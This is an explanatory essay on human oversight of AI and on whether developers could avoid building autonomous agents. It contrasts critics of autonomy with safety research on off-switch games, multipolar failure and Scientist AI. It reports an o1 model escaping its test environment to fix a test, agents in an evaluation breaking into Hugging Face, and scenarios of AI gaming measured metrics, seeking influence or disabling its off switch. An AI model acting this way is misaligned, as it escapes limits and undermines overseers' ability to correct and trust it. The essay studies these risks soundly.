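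Having a person check an AI system's work might protect against disasters even when it lowers accuracy. An accuracy score counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a clerk who checks an AI system's payments introduces 40 errors that cost $100 each to fix, but also stops one payment that would have lost $50,000. The clerk makes the system less accurate overall but saves the company $46,000.

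Creativity is harder to score. Some of Heer's translators produced better translations with the software but still disliked how it influenced their choice of words. Someone writing a speech for a friend's wedding may not care much that AI alone could have written a funnier one.

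## How did AI safety researchers respond?

Human checks on an AI system work only if the system doesn't find a way around them. AI safety researchers were working on that problem before Jordan published his 2018 essay, usually as part of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. They and the critics therefore had much to discuss, but their direct exchanges were mostly short, and the longest barely mentioned AI. The two groups came closest in papers that safety researchers wrote for their own reasons.

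### Alignment as a repair job

Siddarth and colleagues argue that the labs create the alignment problem themselves. The labs want to build powerful machines that pursue ambitious goals autonomously, even though they attribute most of the long-term danger to such machines. The critics consider these machines especially prone to Goodhart's law, and argue that alignment researchers are trying to prevent failures that the design invites. The paper recommends limited systems that people use as part of ordinary social life, where a badly chosen measure can do less harm.

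Norbert Wiener, whom the critics count as an ancestor, described such a failure in 1960. In his example, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximizes production. By the time the owner learns that it should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted the business. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote this passage as an early warning about AI, so safety researchers also count Wiener as a predecessor.

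Wiener's bottle factory example only partly supports the critics. The factory's goal is modest, and a person chose it. Wiener thought the danger came from machines acting too fast for people to intervene, which is a problem with unsupervised operation. But supervision doesn't always prevent harm. Facebook's engineers could have changed how the site ranked posts at any time, yet the critics themselves blame that ranking for serious harm.

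Siddarth and colleagues group safety research with AI ethics, regulation and universal basic income. They write that people in these fields accept autonomous systems as necessary or probably inevitable, and try to limit the damage. They call some of this work crucial while the labs remain powerful, but compare it to diversifying the aristocracy of prerevolutionary France, and warn that it can make the labs look more responsible than they are. They also argue that fear of badly aligned AI encourages centralization, because it suggests that a small group must keep the technology under tight control.

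The paper is more favorable to some individuals. It credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with weakening the goal of autonomy from within AI safety. It also thanks Andrew Critch and Allan Dafoe, who both work on risks from advanced AI. The acknowledgment shows that the critics were in touch with safety researchers, but not that Critch or Dafoe agreed with the critique.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

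Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that defines AI as the study of agents, kept the agents but changed their objective in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Designers usually give a machine a goal, which it pursues as though they had stated it perfectly. Russell instead proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that its ultimate source of information about them should be human behavior. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates these three principles.

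The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Without that uncertainty, even a machine with no survival instinct has a reason to disable its off switch, because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models the choice as a game in which the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to press the switch.

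Suppose a program is considering whether to delete a user's old files to free up space. It estimates an 80 percent chance that the user would be glad, which is worth +10 to the user, and a 20 percent chance that the files matter, in which case deleting them is worth −30. (The numbers are illustrative.) Deleting the files at once has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the program asks first, and the user knows which files matter, the user will allow a good deletion and stop a bad one. Asking is therefore worth

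0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The program scores 6 points higher if it leaves the switch alone, because the user presses the switch only when the deletion would do harm.

This works only if the program treats the user's decision as information. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the program would do better to disable the switch and take the 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine will always prefer to leave a rational person in control of the switch if it assigns some probability to its plan turning out well and some to it turning out badly. Earlier researchers had at best made a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

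Real users make mistakes. If the user chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 8 − 14e. That still beats deleting at once unless the user is wrong more than about 43 percent of the time. But the user has to be much more reliable if the program is more confident:

| Program's confidence that the user would be glad | Value of deleting at once | Value of asking a user who never errs | User error rate above which asking no longer pays |
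|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |

Sometimes a machine should overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But a program that is 99 percent confident makes the same calculation whether it is right or wrong. It therefore has the least reason to defer when it is confident and mistaken, which is when people most need the switch.

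Later work has made the theory more general without removing this weakness. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of machine beliefs and human errors and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* repeats the warning that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain about what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

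Siddarth and colleagues write that Russell's machines would constantly check in with people, which "significantly undermines the goal of autonomy". That is true at first but may not stay true. Suppose each question subtracts 1 point for annoying the user. The program that is 80 percent confident should still ask, since asking gains 6 points, but the one that is 99 percent confident should go ahead, since asking would gain only 0.3. A machine that has learned a user's preferences well would therefore work mostly unsupervised. Russell's proposal takes away a different kind of autonomy, the machine's freedom to keep pursuing a goal that people don't share.

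The critics would also go further than Russell by allowing for people who are unsure of their own goals and work them out by talking to each other. The off-switch game assumes that the person has preferences but can't write them down correctly. A town deciding what to do with an old factory site may have no settled preference for a machine to discover. The residents form one at public meetings, and a machine that predicted the result and started building would skip the discussions that make the decision theirs.

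### Would it be enough to ask each driver?

Jordan criticized technology companies for trying to infer from data what people want, when drivers, for example, could decide on the spot what a faster trip is worth to them. His objection also applies to Russell's third principle, that machines should learn people's preferences from their behavior.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because pressing an off switch expresses a preference in the moment. A navigation program that accounts for its uncertainty about what the driver wants could ask, "Are you in a hurry?"

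But asking people what they want isn't enough when their wishes conflict. The 1,000 drivers heading for the airport may all truthfully say they want the fastest route. If each program obeys its own driver, it is perfectly aligned with its user, but the bridge is as crowded as before. A toll makes drivers weigh the delay they cause other people. Russell's game has only one person and one machine, so it leaves that delay out.

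### Many people and many machines

Some safety researchers had noticed this gap before *How AI Fails Us* appeared. Writing about how AI might contribute to human extinction, Critch and Krueger observed that most technical safety research dealt with one person delegating to one system. They distinguished this case from one person using several systems, several people sharing one system, and many people using many systems, as the drivers do.

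Critch and Krueger expect the simple case, in which one person delegates to one AI system, to be brief. Once someone can delegate effectively to a powerful system, they argue, other people will want a share of the control, the system's creators may disagree about how to use it, and competitors will copy it. They call this the multiplicity thesis. Their example of what can go wrong is the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which arose from interactions between competing firms' trading programs and did not require any single program to malfunction.

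Critch and Krueger also see reason for optimism, because people have often managed to coordinate after inventing something dangerous. Scientists discovered in 1973 that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to ban them 14 years later. Critch and Krueger don't predict which way AI will go, but they think it wise to prepare for situations involving many people and many AI systems before the world needs solutions. This seems right, particularly since AI changes a great deal in 14 years.

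Their paper also conflicts with the critics' picture of safety research. Siddarth and colleagues describe a community largely preoccupied with controlling superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person. Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid starting from that idea. They point out that a virus can kill its host by copying itself quickly, without being more intelligent than the host, and that an AI system might overwhelm people in a similar way. They define an AI system as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether people would call it a tool, an agent or something else.

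They also oppose putting a small group in charge, and recommend oversight by "ideologically, politically, and ethnically diverse people and institutions", partly because sharing control could reduce the incentive to race. Their list of social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely includes economic displacement and the loss of human abilities. Acemoglu's and Bainbridge's work is therefore relevant to safety researchers who take that list seriously.

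Critch and Krueger come closest to Shneiderman in how they describe delegation. They say people need to understand what a system will do (comprehension), tell it what they want (instruction), and regain control when the usual instructions fail. Control includes shutting the system down or taking it apart. They chose these terms to describe what people can do, so that readers would see people as responsible for the systems they use. Shneiderman rejected the word "teammate" for much the same reason.

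Critch and Krueger's argument overlaps only partly with the critiques of autonomy. They are most worried about what they call prepotent AI, which would change the world at least as much as humanity has and which nobody could stop. They ask, "why not build highly beneficial non-prepotent AI instead?" Their concern is a reason to avoid one extreme kind of machine, but not an objection to unsupervised delivery robots or programs that replace clerks.

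Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues came closer to the critics' view of intelligence in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They wrote that much AI research had tried to improve the intelligence of individual agents, and that it was time to work on social intelligence, the ability of groups to solve problems together. They noted that a person without a community and the skills it has passed down cannot achieve much. Siddarth and her coauthors made almost the same point a year later with their example of stone tools. Yet seven of the eight coauthors of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* worked at DeepMind, one of the three labs the critics singled out.

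Dafoe and colleagues also criticized their own field's focus on competition. Many of its famous successes were in games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. In papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), they found that about 10 to 15 percent of citations on multi-agent topics concerned situations of pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics papers. Such situations are rare outside games, since even rival companies usually share an interest in avoiding a price war or a lawsuit.

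Their program includes tools and infrastructure as well as agents. They ask, among other things, what congestion charge would most improve human welfare, and whether a navigation app could get better results than drivers choosing routes on their own while still giving each driver a reason to use it. This is essentially the problem Jordan described with the road to the airport.

Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem because the person's goals take priority over the machine's. Cooperation is mainly "horizontal" because it involves several people whose goals all count. If alignment succeeds, the machine pursues the person's goals, but that person may still have to bargain with other people. A lab could therefore solve alignment as Russell understands it without addressing most of the critics' complaints.

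Cooperation can also be harmful. Dafoe and colleagues warn that the skills agents use to cooperate also help groups exclude outsiders and coerce people. For example, pricing programs that learned to cooperate could keep prices high at every shop in town. Customers often benefit when companies fail to cooperate, which matters when critics recommend cooperation as an alternative to competition.

The critics knew about this research. Siddarth and colleagues say in a note that growing interest in cooperative AI and in human-computer interaction may reduce "the most glaring harms". The critics and Dafoe's group still disagree, partly about agents, which Dafoe's group wanted to build, and partly about goals. Cooperative AI research takes people's basic preferences as given and looks for ways to satisfy more of them, while the critics want technology that also helps people decide what to want.

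### A paragraph on Jordan's essay

A safety researcher replied quickly but briefly to Jordan's essay. Shah (2018) listed it under "Critiques" in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, a research roundup dated April 23, with a summary and one paragraph of opinion. That issue of the newsletter received no comments on the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers discuss technical work.

Rohin Shah worked on risks from advanced AI, but he agreed with parts of Jordan's essay. He thought the media exaggerated those risks, and he agreed that in the near future people would make progress on the kinds of systems Jordan described without giving them human intelligence.

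He objected mainly to Jordan's claim that human-imitative AI wouldn't be sufficient. He asked why an AI with human intelligence couldn't do whatever people would do to build self-driving cars. He could think of possible answers, such as that people have data they don't know how to give the machine, but he wished Jordan had discussed the question.

Shah's objection to Jordan's example is a good one. Jordan imagined AI as a driver, and even a perfect driver can't clear a traffic jam, while Shah imagined it as an engineer who could design the whole road system. But an engineer can't make a city accept a toll. Jordan's claim still holds for the parts of infrastructure that consist of agreements between people, though it is much weaker for the design.

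Shah suspected that the real disagreement was about how close human-imitative AI was, or how early people should start thinking about its risks. This was perceptive, because Jordan's case for working directly on infrastructure depended heavily on human-imitative AI being far off. The question has become more practical now that AI systems prove theorems and write much of the leading labs' software.

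The newsletter led with a paper in which Hadfield-Menell and a coauthor compared alignment to writing a contract, which suggests that safety researchers weren't ignoring institutions at the time. No contract can say what to do in every situation, so people rely on a shared sense of what society will accept. The paper concluded that AI systems would need to learn something similar. Siddarth and colleagues later asked for alignment to start from social norms, law and politics. This is a larger demand because it covers how labs develop AI as well as what the AI learns.

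### Weyl and Alexander

The longest argument began with *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019) by Glen Weyl, an economist who later co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*. Weyl criticized the idea that experts with formal methods should make most policy while the public judges only the results. His extreme example was the rationalist community, a loose group that formed around a blog by Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky and includes many people who worry about AI.

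Weyl compared alignment to a "genius dictator alignment problem", in which people try to ensure that a brilliant dictator will serve the public. He argued that most supporters of democracy would answer that nobody should have such power. He wanted institutions that prevent any small group, or any AI, from becoming so dominant. He also wanted AI to be legible, meaning that people who deal with it know its goals and how it can fail, so they can criticize and limit it. He noted that researchers in human-computer interaction, Shneiderman's field, already worked on this.

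Weyl also argued that alignment, as its supporters pose it, can't be solved, because a narrow community will never formalize everything that matters. The off-switch game is a partial answer, since it assumes a person can't do this and shows how a machine might behave well anyway. But the game doesn't specify who holds the switch, so a machine that deferred perfectly to a dictator would pass Russell's test even though it would be exactly what Weyl feared.

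Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known rationalist blogger, argued in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) that Weyl had combined several questions that have different answers, such as whether to plan from the top down, whether to trust experts or the public, and whether to rely on fixed rules or human judgment. He offered compulsory vaccination and the court-ordered desegregation of American schools, which experts also imposed on an unwilling public, as counterexamples to the Soviet farms and planned city of Brasília that critics of technocracy often cite.

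He especially defended fixed rules, because they make it harder to cheat. A simple program that divides a state into compact voting districts may slightly favor one party, but legislators who draw the map themselves can favor it as much as they like. He also said that doctors who use an algorithm to supplement their own judgment usually do worse than the algorithm alone. Vaccaro and her colleagues later found the same, on average, for people working with AI.

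Alexander, a prominent rationalist, wrote thousands of words about Weyl's essay but did not discuss its attack on alignment research. He wrote only that Weyl's section on AI was much worse than the rest and that it would be "kinder to everyone involved" to pass over it.

In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he knew less about the rationalists than he should. He denied being against rules or technology, noting that he was best known for designing markets and voting systems. He objected to designers who refuse to justify their work in terms that outsiders accept. He said Engelbart, Wiener and other pioneers had held similar views, and that most of the technology people find useful came from critics like them. On AI, he referred readers to his WIRED article and a forthcoming paper with Divya Siddarth, presumably *How AI Fails Us*.

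Other rationalists were more receptive. On LessWrong, a forum the community uses, *Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy and the Rationalist Community* called the essay "pretty good" for an outsider's critique, but said Weyl was not fully familiar with his subject. *How AI Fails Us* seems to have made less of an impression there. A reader who posted a link to it was surprised to find no earlier discussion on the site. The reader recommended the paper and complained that alignment researchers tend to treat AI development as inevitable, and so look for technical fixes or drastic ways to stop it while neglecting ordinary social and economic policy.

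### Which machines extend people?

Alexander's most useful objection, made to Weyl in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, was that Weyl's definition of technocracy was vague enough for him to apply it to any expert work he disliked, including AI research, but not to expert work he liked.

Weyl's answer appears in *It's like poetry, they rhyme*, a LessWrong post that collects parts of the debate. He asked whether Alexander saw no meaningful difference between Engelbart and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, or between the design writer Don Norman and Sam Altman. He agreed that it would be good to define the difference more precisely, but asked whether Alexander thought people should ignore it until somebody did.

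A commenter on the post restated the objection using Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind. Jobs chose the comparison because a bicycle lets a person go much farther on their own effort. The commenter wrote that Weyl's side wants people to build such bicycles instead of replacements for the human intellect, while Alexander's side replies that nobody has a firm criterion for telling them apart. On this view, if Weyl can call a complicated auction a bicycle, Alexander can say the same of an AI assistant that works like an extra part of the brain.

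The post offers a test that scores people rather than machines. It gives one point each for believing in something like the Singularity (a sudden takeoff in technology), looking down on other disciplines, and spending at least half one's time on autonomous machines. It subtracts a point for working on augmentation. Neither Alexander nor Yudkowsky reaches the two points needed for a diagnosis. A funder comparing two proposals could not use the test to decide which machine extends people.

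Weyl is right that people can use a distinction before they can define it. For example, most people know who their friends are without being able to define friendship. But Weyl and his coauthors wanted governments and funders to redirect money based on this distinction, and his own examples show how difficult that would be. In the same debate, he suggested comparing the internet with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to see the difference between the two philosophies. *How AI Fails Us* also contrasts GPT-3 unfavorably with Copilot, a programming assistant. Yet Copilot ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. GitHub had put this model in an editor where a programmer could accept or reject each suggestion.

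A criterion therefore has to apply to a particular use of a technology and define "extend". Whether Heer's translation software meets it could depend on whether the software is judged on control, quality, jobs or creativity. Even a clear judgment can become outdated, because the companies that sell such tools can later turn them into agents.

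## Could developers have declined to build autonomous systems, and would that have been safer?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen predicted that useful AI tools would tend to become agents. Branwen was responding to people who hoped to make AI safe by limiting it to giving advice. Copilot did develop this way, beginning as a tool for programmers and later becoming an agent as well. Any one developer can decline to build autonomous systems, but if the prediction is right, it will lose customers to developers that do build them, unless there is a law against it.

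### From tool to agent

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested Google Maps as a model for safe AI. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described both tools and agents as calculating which action would score highest on some measure, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action.

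Branwen's argument that tools turn into agents has three premises:

- Agents are worth more than tools.
- Systems that can act learn better than systems that can't.
- Some competitors will build agents even if others hold back.

Agents are worth more than systems that only give advice, because people usually want a result. A driver wants to be at the airport, and good directions are only a means to that. Human approval also slows a process down. If a trading firm's program takes one second to calculate each decision and a person takes another second to approve it, a faster program can at most double the firm's speed, because the approval still takes a second. A rival without the approval step can keep getting faster as its program improves.

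Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. Branwen writes that no profitable firm in that business could put many people in the loop. But the loss nearly bankrupted Knight, and a competitor took it over, so the example also shows that speed can be worth less than it seems.

A program can learn more by running its own experiments than by studying records. Suppose engineers want to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 1 and 1,000 degrees at which a seal fails. A program that only has records of tests at random temperatures needs roughly a thousand of them, while one that chooses each test needs about ten, because it can start at 500 and halve the range every time. Similarly, AlphaGo reached professional level by imitating recorded human games and became superhuman by playing against itself.

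This is a good argument for letting systems act in some setting, but it doesn't show that they must act unsupervised in the real world. The program could print each temperature for a technician to set. AlphaGo needed only a simulated board. Branwen even counts a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine as an action, though that choice endangers no one.

Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act. This holds for an agent that has learned when to do nothing, but safety researchers worry about agents that haven't learned this.

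Branwen concedes that laws and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks there will always be competitive pressure to adopt them. Such pressure can last a long time without leading to adoption. Airlines would save money without pilots, yet regulators still require two in the cockpit of a large passenger plane. No airline loses customers to its rivals by following the rule, because it applies to all of them. The rule is also easier to enforce than one on software would be, because an inspector can see who is in a cockpit much more easily than find out how a company uses its software.

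### Broad ability from bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that AI could become very capable without becoming an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that studies of superintelligence had typically treated it as a mind pursuing a goal. He preferred to start from what AI systems do, which is to provide services by performing tasks.

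*AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation program translates a page and then stops. In Drexler's account, general ability comes from having many services, including some that develop new ones. A city that wanted a bridge could use one service to draw designs, another to calculate loads and a third to estimate costs. Its engineers could compare the results, and none of the services would need a goal that lasted beyond its task.

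Branwen lists Drexler's report as an argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents. Drexler, however, claimed that developers could get general ability without building agents. He did not expect agents to disappear, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

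Siddarth and colleagues had a different reason for thinking that autonomy was a choice. They thought that funding and ideas determine the direction of research, and that funders who had admired Engelbart as much as McCarthy would have gotten different machines. If they were right, investors and governments create some of the market pressure themselves. For example, Brynjolfsson pointed out that the United States taxed wages more heavily than capital gains.

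### Dots and Muse

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called Dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot gets its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Meta sells a rival called Muse. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) notes that both can access users' email, logins and calendars.

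Competition seems to have sped up the release of autonomous agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported on December 2 that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month, about two months after launching them for those paying $100. A startup called Instinct sells a similar agent. This is much as Branwen predicted, and it would have surprised anyone who expected companies to sell only AI that gives advice.

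But Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, and simple arithmetic shows why customers might want that. Suppose an agent saves its user $10 worth of time on each purchase, and a mistake costs $300. Approving a purchase takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time and catches every mistake. (The figures are illustrative.)

| How often the agent makes a mistake | Value per purchase without approval | Value per purchase with approval |
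|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $7.00 | $9.50 |
| 1 in 600 | $9.50 | $9.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9.70 | $9.50 |

So people can prefer an agent to a tool and still want the agent to ask for approval. Once mistakes are rarer than 1 in 600, the user is better off turning approvals off. But if each mistake also costs other people $3,000, approvals are worth the trouble overall until mistakes are rarer than 1 in 6,600. Because the user doesn't pay that $3,000, they may turn approvals off too early.

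The critics can point to OpenAI's finances. Forlini cites reports that the company expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and was struggling to raise $20 billion. Those figures cover the whole company, so they don't show whether Dots lose money, and OpenAI has made Dots cheaper to run by sending many tasks to less expensive models. Still, a company that spends so much more than it earns depends on what investors believe as well as what customers will pay for.

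OpenAI also showed that a company in a race can delay a model. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI unveiled Dots less than a day after delaying a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. OpenAI still launched the agents, using the older GPT-6 Astra.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

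The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the estimates for individual models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained in March that the then-leading model's estimated horizon of about 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true horizon of a model estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

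Messier work is harder for models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark estimates of models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google found. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff judged none of the results useful.

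A time horizon measures how hard a task a model can finish, not whether people should leave the model unsupervised. People could inspect a 27-hour job at every stage, and they have good reason to if the model succeeds only half the time. But as jobs get longer, pausing for human review uses up more of the time the model saves, so the pressure Branwen described gets stronger.

It is unclear whether developers could have reached similar abilities another way, because the leading labs all pursued agents and no lab with comparable money built only bounded services. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, argues that engineers can't make AI a docile tool just by wishing, because training it to be effective also makes it more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix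 a broken test. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to solve hard problems, so the example is evidence about that kind of training. A system that had learned only to explain and predict might behave differently.

### Failures that nobody intends

Developers might not have avoided the danger by declining to build agents. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways that people could lose control of AI, one gradual and one fairly sudden. In the gradual one, people use machine learning to run more and more of society, and Goodhart's law applies throughout because the systems optimize what people can measure. Suppose a city judges its police by reported crime. A system optimizing that number might lower it by preventing burglaries or by making them harder to report. If other systems write the summaries that officials read, the officials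 see crime falling and have no independent way to check.

In Christiano's second scenario, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. They behave well until a war or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, after which people can't get rid of them.

The second scenario clearly needs agents, and the first may need them too. According to a comment on Christiano's essay, the systems in the first scenario are neither narrow nor without agency. If that is right, the essay is mostly a warning about agents. But the mechanism it describes also works in simpler systems, though perhaps with less disastrous results. Facebook's ranking program, for example, did harm by maximizing engagement, even though it did hardly any planning.

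*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) focused on processes that continue no matter who carries out each step. Its everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone stops to look in a window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The person in front may change several times, but the group still arrives.

Critch's main scenario is the "production web". Companies buy software that helps managers, then let it do the managing, and those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, faster than regulators can follow. They sell people wonderful products at low prices, but eventually use up resources that people need to live. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. The outcome is the same each time because competition drives it, so fixing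 or shutting down one company would change little. He therefore wants both to give AI systems strong preferences against displacing people and to reduce competitive pressure itself.

This could happen even if each company's software served its owners, who presumably want to live. As with the drivers on the bridge, the best explanation is that each owner gets all the profit from their own company but suffers only a small part of the harm. But drivers can agree to a toll, and owners can back a law, so extinction also requires governments to fail, which Critch assumes they do. Extinction is therefore much less certain than his more modest point that systems which each work as intended can together produce an outcome nobody wanted.

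Critch also imagines two countries that use computers to monitor each other for signs of attack. In one version the computers retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people make the decision, but they have orders to retaliate if the computer reports an attack, so the result is the same. A person in the loop is little help if their only information comes from the machine and they are permitted only one response.

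### A chain of automated firms

Jordan's intelligent infrastructure would connect many automated systems, so this risk applies to it. Suppose pharmacies, a wholesaler, a drugmaker and an ingredient supplier each have a program that orders stock. Every week, the program replaces whatever its firm sold and adjusts the firm's reserve to equal that week's sales. Patients have been buying 100 boxes of a drug a week, then start buying 110.

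| Boxes' worth | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Pharmacies order | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Drugmaker orders | 100 | 180 | 60 |
| Ingredient supplier orders | 100 | 260 | 0 |

The pharmacies sell 110 boxes and want 10 more in reserve, so they order 120. The wholesaler treats those 120 as its own sales, adds 20 to its reserve and orders 140, and so on up the chain. The chemical plant at the end gets orders for enough to make 260 boxes one week and no orders the next, although patients are buying only 10 percent more than before.

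Human managers cause swings like this too, which economists call the bullwhip effect, but automation can make them much faster. If the programs order every hour, the plant goes from its busiest hour to its emptiest before managers have met to discuss the problem. If a bank's program also cuts off credit when a company's orders stop, the plant could be in serious trouble by the evening. No program in the chain has a goal beyond its next order or loan. Every manager can see and stop their own firm's program, but a wholesaler that went back to approving orders by hand might deliver late and lose the pharmacies to a faster rival.

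The programs have no motives to correct, but the structure of the chain can be changed. Connecting systems can reduce the danger as well as create it. If every firm could see what patients were buying and based its reserve on that, the ingredient supplier would order 150 boxes' worth in the first week and 110 in the second. Working out how firms can share such data is part of the work Jordan wanted engineers to do.

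Another reply is to limit what each system can do, so that no single error has a large effect. Suppose none of the programs may change an order by more than 20 percent from the week before without a person's approval. Without approval, they would then order at most 120 boxes' worth from the plant in the first week and at least 96 in the second. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together, similarly recommends automated monitoring that halts an agent or calls in a person when something looks wrong. But if an epidemic doubles demand, the pharmacies would need approval for the extra boxes just when everyone is busiest.

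Limits are weaker protection when every firm uses the same model, because the same error can occur at every firm without spreading from one to another. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, warns that agents built alike can fail together, and that the failure then looks like agreement. If a thousand pharmacies make the same mistake and each cuts its order for a drug by 20 percent, each stays within its limit, but patients are still short of the drug.

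### Proposals for restraint

In 2025 several researchers argued for holding back on autonomy, though they disagreed about how much of it to give up. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted the field to develop powerful AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain data, and another answers questions by working out how likely each answer is under those theories. Unlike Russell's machines, which defer to people because they are unsure what people want, a Scientist AI would have no goal to pursue.

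It would help researchers form hypotheses and plan experiments, and it might help them build more advanced AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. Suppose a hospital's agent proposes to cancel a contract with a backup supplier. The Scientist AI gives 70 percent probability to a theory on which this carries a 0.1 percent risk of a dangerous shortage, and 30 percent to a theory on which the risk is 5 percent. (The numbers are illustrative.) The overall risk is

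0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.57%

If the hospital accepts a risk of no more than 1 percent, the guardrail blocks the cancellation. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1 percent and allowed it.

Predictions can also influence events, such as when a forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system answer as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world, so that it couldn't make its own forecasts come true.

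The main objection is that a Scientist AI would be easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it which action would make the most money, use a simple program to take that action, report the result back and ask again. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* raises this problem for tools in general, but adds that people could misuse the methods behind any safe AI, so the risk is hardly a reason to abandon the research. A guardrail also works only where companies install it. In the drug chain, it would have to consider all the firms together, because each order looks harmless on its own.

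In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, accept agents but oppose full autonomy. They argue that the more control people hand over, the greater the risks to people. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that thousands of Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked other warning systems and found no attack. Unlike the people in Critch's story, they had a second source of information and were allowed to do nothing.

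In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

Mitchell's proposal is hard to apply because it is unclear what should count as fully autonomous. The top level of the paper's scale is a system that writes and runs its own code. Programmers now use such systems every day, usually on tasks they have chosen and with results they can reject. A ban on all of these systems would be very hard to pass, and almost no product on sale would fall under a narrower ban on systems with no human limits. A workable rule would probably have to name particular powers, such as moving money or changing the agent's own permissions.

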